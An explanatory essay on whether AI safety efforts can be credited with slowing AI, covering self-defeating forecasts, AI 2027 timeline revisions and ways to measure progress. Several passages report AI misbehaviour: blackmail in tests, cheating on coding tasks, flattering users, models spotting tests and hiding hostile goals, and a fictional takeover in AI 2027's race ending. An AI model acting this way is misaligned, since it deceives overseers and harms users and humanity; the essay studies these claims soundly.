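# Crediting safety efforts with an AI slowdown: how to tell an averted risk from a wrong forecast

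## Why can a warning that worked look like a false alarm?

For years some researchers, company leaders and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could soon become powerful enough to do enormous harm, and many of them work to slow it down or make it safer. If the harm does not come, their work may have prevented it, or they may have been wrong about the danger, and the absence of harm alone cannot show which. The same is true of any warning that people act on. This problem now matters in practice for AI because some companies delayed training new models in 2026 and gave safety as the reason.

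In an invented example, a hydrologist warns a river town in September that the winter flood will probably come over its four-metre dyke. The council borrows money to raise the dyke to five metres, and the streets stay dry all winter. The river may have risen to 4.6 metres in January, in which case the extra metre kept the water out. Or it may never have passed three metres, in which case the old dyke would have been enough and the town is repaying a loan for work it didn't need. A resident who looks only at the street can't tell which happened.

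The river gauge reading from January shows which story is true, because it shows whether the water would have come over a four-metre dyke. The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had taken a given action. The harm that the new dyke averted is the damage in the counterfactual winter minus the damage in the real one. The dyke averted a flood in the town if the river reached 4.6 metres, and nothing if it stopped at three. AI has no such gauge, and that causes most of the difficulty in telling an averted risk from a wrong forecast.

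### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The town could take the hydrologist's sentence as a prediction or as a warning. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, distinguishes predictions in the pure sense, which are what the speaker would bet on, from warnings, which are what the speaker expects unless people act. A warning in this sense is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what happens if a stated condition holds (here, "if nobody raises the dyke"). If the town raises the dyke and the winter passes without a flood, that counts against a flat prediction of a flood but not against the warning, because its condition never held.

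Two forecasts from the Cold War show the difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026), a sceptic's collection of failed predictions of doom, quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who said in 1979 that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. His prediction was unconditional, so nobody can defend it by claiming that someone prevented the war. The 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* made a conditional forecast, that humanity would perish unless it soon got rid of its nuclear weapons. Governments have since cut their stockpiles but not abolished them, so the condition for disaster has been met for more than forty years without a disaster. That is evidence against the forecast, although its defenders can reply that "soon" did not set a date.

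Schubert thinks people slide between predicting disaster if nobody acts and predicting disaster outright. Everyone expects somebody to act, so the conditional warning moves few listeners, and a speaker who wants action does better to leave out the "if". The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists may do something similar. They tend to be more conservative in their papers than in the popular media, perhaps because they fear that a forecast that allowed for society's response would weaken that response. If the disaster then doesn't happen, critics judge the speaker by the unconditional prediction.

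Sometimes a forecast sets off the response that defeats it. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) called this a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes what people do so much that it does not come true. It is now usually called a self-defeating forecast. Its counterpart is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Merton illustrated with a parable of a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. The economics reference site Econlib gives the example of twentieth-century warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation, which helped spur the farm research that made starvation unlikely. An older case is the biblical Jonah, who fled rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh because he feared that the inhabitants would repent and God would forgive them. He eventually announced it, the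 inhabitants repented, and God spared the city.

Calling a forecast self-defeating, in Merton's sense, means claiming that people would have behaved differently without it. A famous forecast followed by a quiet outcome isn't enough to show that. Merton could say that his bank would have survived for years because he had made the bank up. When he turned to real events, he looked for a comparison. White trade unionists of his day justified keeping Black workers out of their unions by calling them strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and pointed out that it had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had let Black workers in.

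An accurate forecast of a disaster is usually possible even when people will try to prevent it, as a reader who commented on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* showed. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster announces and *f*(*p*) is the true probability once people have heard it, the forecast is accurate when *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose the flood has an 80 per cent chance if nobody expects it, and people lay more sandbags the higher the announced risk, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Announcing 80 per cent lowers the true chance to 32 per cent, but announcing 50 per cent lowers it to exactly 50, so that forecast is accurate. At least one accurate forecast exists as long as *f* is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps.

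A dyke, however, is either built or not. Suppose the council builds one only if the announced flood risk is 50 per cent or more. The true risk is then 80 per cent after any lower announcement and perhaps 5 per cent after any higher one, so no single forecast can be accurate. The hydrologist can still be accurate by giving two conditional forecasts, 80 per cent without the new dyke and 5 per cent with it. A hydrologist who announces only the 80 per cent will look like an alarmist after the dyke is built, even though that figure was correct for a town that did nothing.

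The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. The resident who sees a dry street and concludes that there was never much danger, even though the river had reached 4.6 metres, is making this mistake. During the Covid-19 pandemic many people called it the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had described a different problem by that name in 1981. His paradox concerns who falls ill, not how people judge a danger once it has passed. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where most of the harm comes from moderate drinkers because they far outnumber heavy drinkers, even though each is at fairly low risk.

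### Four explanations for a harm that did not come

When a predicted harm has stayed away, there are four explanations to consider, and more than one can be partly true.

- The action averted the harm. The river reached 4.6 metres and met a five-metre dyke.
- The forecast was wrong. The hydrologist misjudged how the valley drains, and a flood was never likely.
- The harm is only late. The snow is still on the hills, and the water will come in April or the winter after.
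- The forecast was sound and the town was lucky. The chance of a flood really was 80 per cent, and this winter was one of the other twenty in a hundred.

The river gauge is less informative than it first seemed, because it can show whether the dyke averted a flood but not always whether the council was right to build it. If the river reached 4.6 metres, the dyke averted a flood. It didn't if the river reached only three metres, but that reading is equally consistent with a bad forecast, a flood that is still to come, and a lucky winter. The council was right to build in the last two cases.

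Critics of AI warnings find the appeal to luck too convenient. Mueller responds to the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade by remarking that, if everyone is still here in ten years, the people who made it will be free to announce that they were "90 percent right". His criticism is fair in that one decade of survival cannot refute a forecast that made survival nine times as likely as extinction. But this is true of all probabilistic forecasts. One dry day cannot refute a weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain either, but listeners can judge her over hundreds of days, whereas nobody has hundreds of decades in which to judge a forecast of extinction.

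People who ignore a danger can also go years without a disaster. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes two imaginary civilisations, one that watches for asteroids and deflects them and another that spends nothing on the problem. The second has a perfect safety record until a large asteroid wipes it out, and then nobody is left to learn from the mistake. The first has evidence beyond its safety record, because its astronomers have seen the asteroids it deflected.

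### What full credit requires

Someone who says that warnings about AI averted a disaster by slowing AI down is claiming that the warnings caused people to act, that those actions slowed AI, and that the slowdown reduced the harm. Safety research might also reduce the harm without slowing AI, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. "Slowed" means that AI progressed more slowly than it would have if people hadn't acted on the warnings. A drop in the pace of progress from one year to the next isn't enough to show this, because it may have other causes.

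The probabilities of the three claims multiply. Someone who thinks the first is 70 per cent likely, and each of the others 70 per cent likely given the claims before it, should put the whole chain at about 34 per cent. Any one claim can also fail while the other two seem well supported.

An action that follows a warning may have had another cause. A council that raises a dyke after a flood warning may have planned to do so anyway, to carry a new road. An AI company may put off a training run because its chips are late, and mention safety in the announcement. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) discusses the motives that commentators impute to companies that now suggest coordinating to slow AI: making the product sound impressive, drawing attention away from nearer harms, and getting regulators to shut out smaller rivals. He rejects them all, partly because the leaders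 of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but weaker evidence that safety concerns caused any particular delay, since a company with sincere leaders can also run short of chips. Many other warnings lead to no action at all. Schubert thinks people are more likely to "sleepwalk" into a disaster when they cannot easily see it coming, and he counts the financial crisis and possibly advanced AI as examples.

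Even when a warning leads to action, the action may not slow AI, just as water may come round the end of the dyke the town has raised. A company may halt one training run but move its staff and chips to another project, or a competitor may carry on with the same work. This is called displacement. Some efforts may even have made AI progress faster. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, suggests that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with roots among people worried about AI, arguably contributed to the field mainly by helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. If that is right, the warning led to action that sped AI up.

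Even a real slowdown may not reduce the harm. If AI arrives six months later and nobody has used the extra time to prepare, the same harm comes six months later. Or the systems might have been harmless at either speed, just as the new dyke makes no difference in a winter when the river stays at three metres. A commenter under Valentine's post argued that if little has changed by 2028, that is evidence that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will take longer to arrive, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. Someone who shows only that a pause slowed AI has still shown that the pause had an effect, even if the danger later turns out to have been imaginary.

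### Valentine's question

Valentine's June 2025 post was mainly about a forecast that could not yet be judged: *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast and dangerous AI progress published about two months earlier. Valentine expected readers to have a fair idea by January 2028 of how much of the scenario had come true, but noted that it "interacts with what it's predicting". If it failed, its defenders could say that it might well have come true had it not gone viral, and could keep frightening people on the ground that doing so was finally working.

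Valentine also suggested that the predictions might fail because many people in the AI risk community carry some very early distress that makes the world look more dire to them than it is. Gloomy forecasts would then spread among them partly because they are gloomy. Valentine asked how 2028 should look if this distress had distorted the predictions, compared with how it should look if publishing them had stopped them from coming true.

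The replies discussed the distress more than the publicity. One commenter thought the evidence was already available in what people dwell on. The date when powerful AI arrives matters more to people's feelings than to their strategy, while research into the inner workings of AI models matters more to their strategy. The commenter guessed that the emotional group is larger. That may be so, but the test concerns how people arrived at their forecast, and frightened people's forecasts are sometimes right. Another commenter expected the coming years to do little to distinguish "AI Doom" from "AI fizzle", since his models of the two made many of the same predictions for those years.

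Valentine's pair of possibilities left out a third, raised in the comments, that the predicted event is only late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, that he now put the chance at 50 per cent by the end of 2028, and that his estimate had lengthened by about a year over the past year. *AI 2027* had been public for only a few months of that year, so its own influence can hardly explain much of the change. An author who revises a date in this way has not averted anything or given up the forecast.

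Nobody in the discussion offered a good test for the claim that publicity had prevented the scenario, but the chain provides at least the outline of one. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to name people who acted differently because of *AI 2027* and show that their actions made AI progress slower than it would otherwise have been.

So far, AI has not fallen behind the forecasts. In November 2026, the Dutch writer Bregman (2026) wrote in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that the world was five months ahead of the scariest predictions. Even if he is right, safety efforts may have slowed AI, because it might have been further ahead without them.

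## What did the AI forecasts predict, and what could prove them wrong?

Most forecasts of dangerous AI predict both when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do. Either prediction can be wrong while the other is right. AI that outperforms every human expert might arrive in 2027 and do little harm, or arrive in 2045 and kill everyone.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes both kinds of prediction. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the co-author Eli Lifland said that on the large questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether AIs would be misaligned (pursue goals their developers didn't intend), he and his colleagues tried to write down what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story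 a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. It would count against the forecast if real AIs reliably did what their developers intend, but hardly so if they ended up with some other unwanted goal.

### The scenario and its two endings

The story starts in mid-2025. By early 2026, AI is automating a good deal of coding, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power. During 2027, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, automates all of its coding and then develops superintelligence. One of its models, Agent-4, turns against the people who run it, and the company's leaders have to decide whether to slow down.

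In the "race" ending they carry on, and the AIs kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The authors wrote this ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending, in which things go better, because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. S.K., a writer on LessWrong, points out that even the authors admit the hopeful version makes optimistic technical assumptions.

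One of the two endings of *AI 2027* includes a slowdown, so humanity's survival to 2031 would not by itself refute the scenario. Its defenders could say that the world followed the slowdown ending. The predictions for the period before the endings diverge are easier to test, because both endings share them.

The title has misled many readers about the dates. When the scenario appeared, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year can fall well before the median when much of the probability is spread over later years. For example, someone might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per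 cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029. The most likely year is then 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasts in *AI 2027* had been pushed back. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new dates as the early 2030s instead of 2027 for AI that codes autonomously, and 2034 for superintelligence. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, explained that journalists had compared an old most likely year with the output of a new model, and had mistaken Lifland's slower settings for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Anyone crediting safety efforts with the delay therefore has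 to account for roughly two and a half to three and a half years, rather than the seven between 2027 and 2034.

### Why the dates moved

The medians below come from the AI Futures Project's own record up to January 2026 and from its three later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: a gap between benchmark scores and real work. Lifland: two early models of AI progress, with an allowance for their flaws |
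| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. Kokotajlo: largely agreed with another researcher's assessment |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland: interim results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The completed model, with personal adjustments |
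| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Similar dates from three separate methods |
| November 2026 | No median; the authors' chances of AGI before 2028 ran from 35 to 65 per cent | As for Kokotajlo | Evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the turn towards earlier dates mostly in terms of an "automated coder", a milestone AI reaches when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of their evidence came from METR, a research group that measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI models start to fail at it. Kokotajlo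 shortened his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every five and a half months to every four. He also lowered the requirement for an automated coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling.

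The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added methods that don't depend on task lengths. One uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift stood at 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The group also derived a doubling time of three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gives late 2027 instead. Another method extrapolated the leading company's revenue, and the group was struck that all the methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs each time and acknowledged that they might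 have leaned towards their existing views.

None of the reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland listed for moving their dates later was a slowdown for the sake of safety, which weakens any later claim that warnings added those years. Lifland's correction of a mistake in his model, for example, did not reflect a change at any AI company. The timing doesn't fit the claim either, since nearly all the lengthening happened in 2025 and the companies' safety delays came in 2026. The listed reasons are not quite conclusive, because forecasters can observe that progress is "somewhat slower" without knowing why. If extra safety testing had quietly held a company back, they might have recorded the result as an ordinary technical trend. Anyone who believes that happened would have to show that the testing took place and that it delayed the company.

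Kokotajlo and Lifland had also changed their forecasts by thirty or forty years before *AI 2027* was published. Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. A later slip of two or three years therefore needs no special explanation.

Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project hadn't decided whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its background papers implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed the opposite. The August update settled this by making all the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so governments and companies can now delay AI without proving the forecasts wrong. The earlier dates are harder to judge, because two forecasters could have given the same median when only one of them was allowing for a slowdown.

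### How the scenario compares with events

Only the scenario's early chapters can be graded so far. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent, and in August the group put it at 70 to 90 per cent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on schedule. For 2026, they counted the prediction about coding automation as a success and the one about the Chinese government taking over AI projects as a miss.

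The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average the scores. In February they got 58 to 66 per cent by averaging over categories of prediction, but across individual predictions the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the headline figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, which is closer to what AI does in practice, had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the level in the scenario. Revenue is relevant because customers pay for useful work, not test scores, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

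METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent. The five-month lead, the same figure that Bregman used, is based on how much AI accelerates AI research, as estimated at one company. On the wider set of measures that the group graded in August, the world was still a little behind *AI 2027*.

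The November update reports that every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Its simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Its full model gave February 2027 when limited to runs that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when those runs also had to show a slower speed-up in May. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", although the update also calls for such a slowdown.

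*AI 2027* stated in 2025 that its scenario was not a recommendation and that its goal was predictive accuracy. By July 2026, the group behind it was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments took up the proposal because of the forecast, the forecast would become self-defeating in Merton's sense. Axios also reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, but this does not show that he did anything because of it.

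Not everyone accepted the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely confirmed METR's findings on how far AI has automated AI research, then grew uneasy about what people were inferring from them. People who expect AGI much later often accept that this automation is happening, but argue that the next step will be slow because AI needs data from fields outside AI research. Tadepalli notes that METR's report has no evidence on that step. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, which would mean AI itself contributed less to it.

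### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In an official forecast in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The forecast did not predict whether this AI would cause harm.

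In late 2025 the safety research organisation Redwood Research tried to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precise enough to be proved wrong. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets the term as AI that can do virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific work of any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AIs obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast is false. The author gave it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress far above existing trends.

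The post also includes a timetable of what Anthropic should expect before March 2027, since the company had published little about this. The author compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to 60 per cent of its length and worked backwards from March 2027. On this timetable, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September, and can do virtually all research engineering by December. The author expected only about a twofold speed-up by early 2027. The two forecasts differ enough to be tested before March 2027.

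The speed-up has been hard to measure. For roughly the first half of 2026, the AI Futures Project had an Anthropic staff survey that put the coding speed-up at a factor of 4, a researcher's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and a METR experiment that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR itself thought its result was too low. Anthropic was ahead of the timetable if its employees were right and behind it on either of the other figures. METR's November estimate favours Anthropic, because making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Redwood's expectation of about 2 for engineers by early 2027 now looks too low. Anthropic still has a long way to go by July, and its wording was loose enough that the author had to guess whether "we expect" meant a probability of about 50 per cent. If it did, a single miss would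 not discredit Anthropic's forecasting.

Company leaders have forecast AI progress fairly well lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions), the public and AI experts had mostly underestimated progress. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But unlike an outside forecaster, Anthropic can make its own forecast fail by delaying training. Its forecast included no condition about slowdowns, so if it delayed training for safety and then missed the date, people would be left arguing about whether the date had ever been realistic.

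### A warning that survival cannot test

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. The prediction has no date. If governments stop anyone from building it, people could live for centuries without finding out whether the prediction was right. If someone builds it and everyone dies, the prediction was right, but nobody will be alive to confirm it. The prediction would be proved wrong only if someone built superintelligence this way and humanity survived.

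The claim is therefore falsifiable, but the decisive test would require doing what the book advises against. A successful ban wouldn't confirm the claim, because the absence of a disaster wouldn't show that the ban was needed.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the problem lies in the theory behind the claim. They ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that already exist, since they agree it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence. If the theory predicts nothing about those systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". The three have a stake in the answer, because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

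Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training shapes what an AI does without giving its developers control over the motives it ends up with. They compare training with evolution, which shaped humans to survive but left them with a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly, much as learning does in a brain. A child who learns from people who all condemn lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too. If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers should mostly get the motives they train for, and this should already be visible in today's systems.

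Both sides think the misbehaviour of current AI models fits their theory. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users into delusion, and say their theory of alien drives predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human behaviours, and rare in the models. S.K., who annotated their whole essay, replied with stranger cases, such as a version of ChatGPT that adopted a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post its messages online. Neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien, so each could fit the same list to its own theory afterwards.

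Barnett and colleagues give more weight to the fact that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting hidden malice anyway to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. S.K. objects that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. On this view, a weak AI would behave in a friendly way whether its goals were good or bad.

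If that is so, the objection of unfalsifiability applies equally to both sides. Both theories would predict years of friendly chatbots equally well, so seeing them would neither count against Yudkowsky and Soares nor support the view that training works. The cookie comparison is persuasive because people have long experience of colleagues, nearly all of whom could have poisoned somebody and didn't, but nobody has experience of AIs that could take over and chose not to. Barnett and colleagues can still say that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts extinction, and many people will agree, but that argument is about which view to start from, not which theory is testable.

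Barnett and colleagues' forecast is easier to prove wrong than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when it would succeed if it tried, so safety methods can be tested only before the line and must work the first time after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stretch in which AI is like Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. They say developers will notice and fix problems during that stretch, as they did between the first GPT model and GPT-5. This forecast could fail well before any catastrophe, for instance if serious faults kept returning in each stronger model after developers thought they had fixed them. If the fixes held, Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that everything so far had happened before the line, so the complaint against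 them is fair to that extent.

A warning that is almost impossible to test in advance can still be a reason for caution, provided there is some basis for the estimated probability of harm. S.K. gives the example of a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of bringing about utopia, and says that nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible.

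### Where the sides expect different things

A prediction can help settle the dispute in time only if it can be checked before the harm would occur and the two sides expect different results from a measurement they both accept. Benchmark scores are poor for this purpose, although they are the easiest thing to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can agree about future scores but disagree about what they mean, and gives Lifland and Mechanize as an example. Even if a model beat every test on schedule, Mechanize could still expect decades of work before AI can do most jobs.

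The forecasts of automated research are easier to test. Lifland and Mowshowitz give different odds that a leading company will have AI it would choose over its human researchers by the end of 2027. Staff at the company would know first, so outsiders would need an organization like METR to investigate from inside. People will probably disagree more sharply about the next step. Lifland and his co-authors expect AI that can do research to lead quickly to AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work, while the sceptics whom Tadepalli describes expect it to stall for lack of data from other fields. If a superhuman AI researcher appears and AI is still mediocre at most other professions two years later, that will disprove the fast scenario's central prediction without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

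Predictions about what AIs will want are much less developed than predictions about timing. The authors themselves described the specific AI goals in *AI 2027* as a long shot, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's eventual preferences are practically impossible to predict. The dates will probably be settled first, but only if AI development continues at close to full speed. If companies slow down substantially in 2027, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher at the end of the year won't count against the forecast by Lifland and his colleagues until someone works out how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

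## How would one know that AI progress had slowed?

Researchers have to establish that AI progress has slowed before they can say why, and progress has no natural unit. They track it through the computing power companies buy, models' test scores, the length of tasks models can finish, how well models predict text, and the release dates of new models. Any of these can slow when AI progress has not, or stay steady through a real slowdown. Even with a perfect measure, researchers would still have to estimate how fast AI would otherwise have progressed.

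### Computing power

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Growth may have slowed further more recently, but the drop is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

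Other measures give different growth rates. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though that period includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a fourfold yearly rise in Anthropic's spending on computing power. According to the same page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

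Chip sales are also a poor guide to what developers do with the chips. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A company that halted a training run for safety would keep its chips and could use them to serve customers until training resumed, so sales figures would look the same as if it had never stopped.

### Test scores

A single test stops being useful for measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test published in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9 per cent. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93 per cent. Anyone watching only this test would have mistaken that limit for a near halt in progress.

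The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch has described the statistical method for a mathematics index that it built to match. The probability that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Because the method estimates difficulty and ability together, it can compare models that took different tests.

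The record on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. With the older kind of model, it had risen by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the records up to June 2026, and the line reaches 168 in mid-November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new record is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the top of the range where Epoch expected nine out of ten new records to fall.

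Judging by chip sales, growth in computing power fell by more than half after 2023. But according to Epoch AI, improvement on its index of test scores became 90 per cent faster from April 2024. Someone who looked only at chip sales would therefore have reported a slowdown in the year that AI progress sped up. The two measures probably diverged because companies had begun to rely more on reinforcement learning and got more ability out of each chip.

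Different tests can also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures. Progress had sped up on Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, but not on the fourth measure, which was based on a test called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained their models much for such conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work could have been slower all along without affecting them much.

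### The length of a task

METR gives the same tasks to AI models and human experts, and records how long the experts take. METR then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent, which was about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

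The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, but METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable. In November it introduced much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

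A slowdown would show up as a longer doubling time, which is more dependable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

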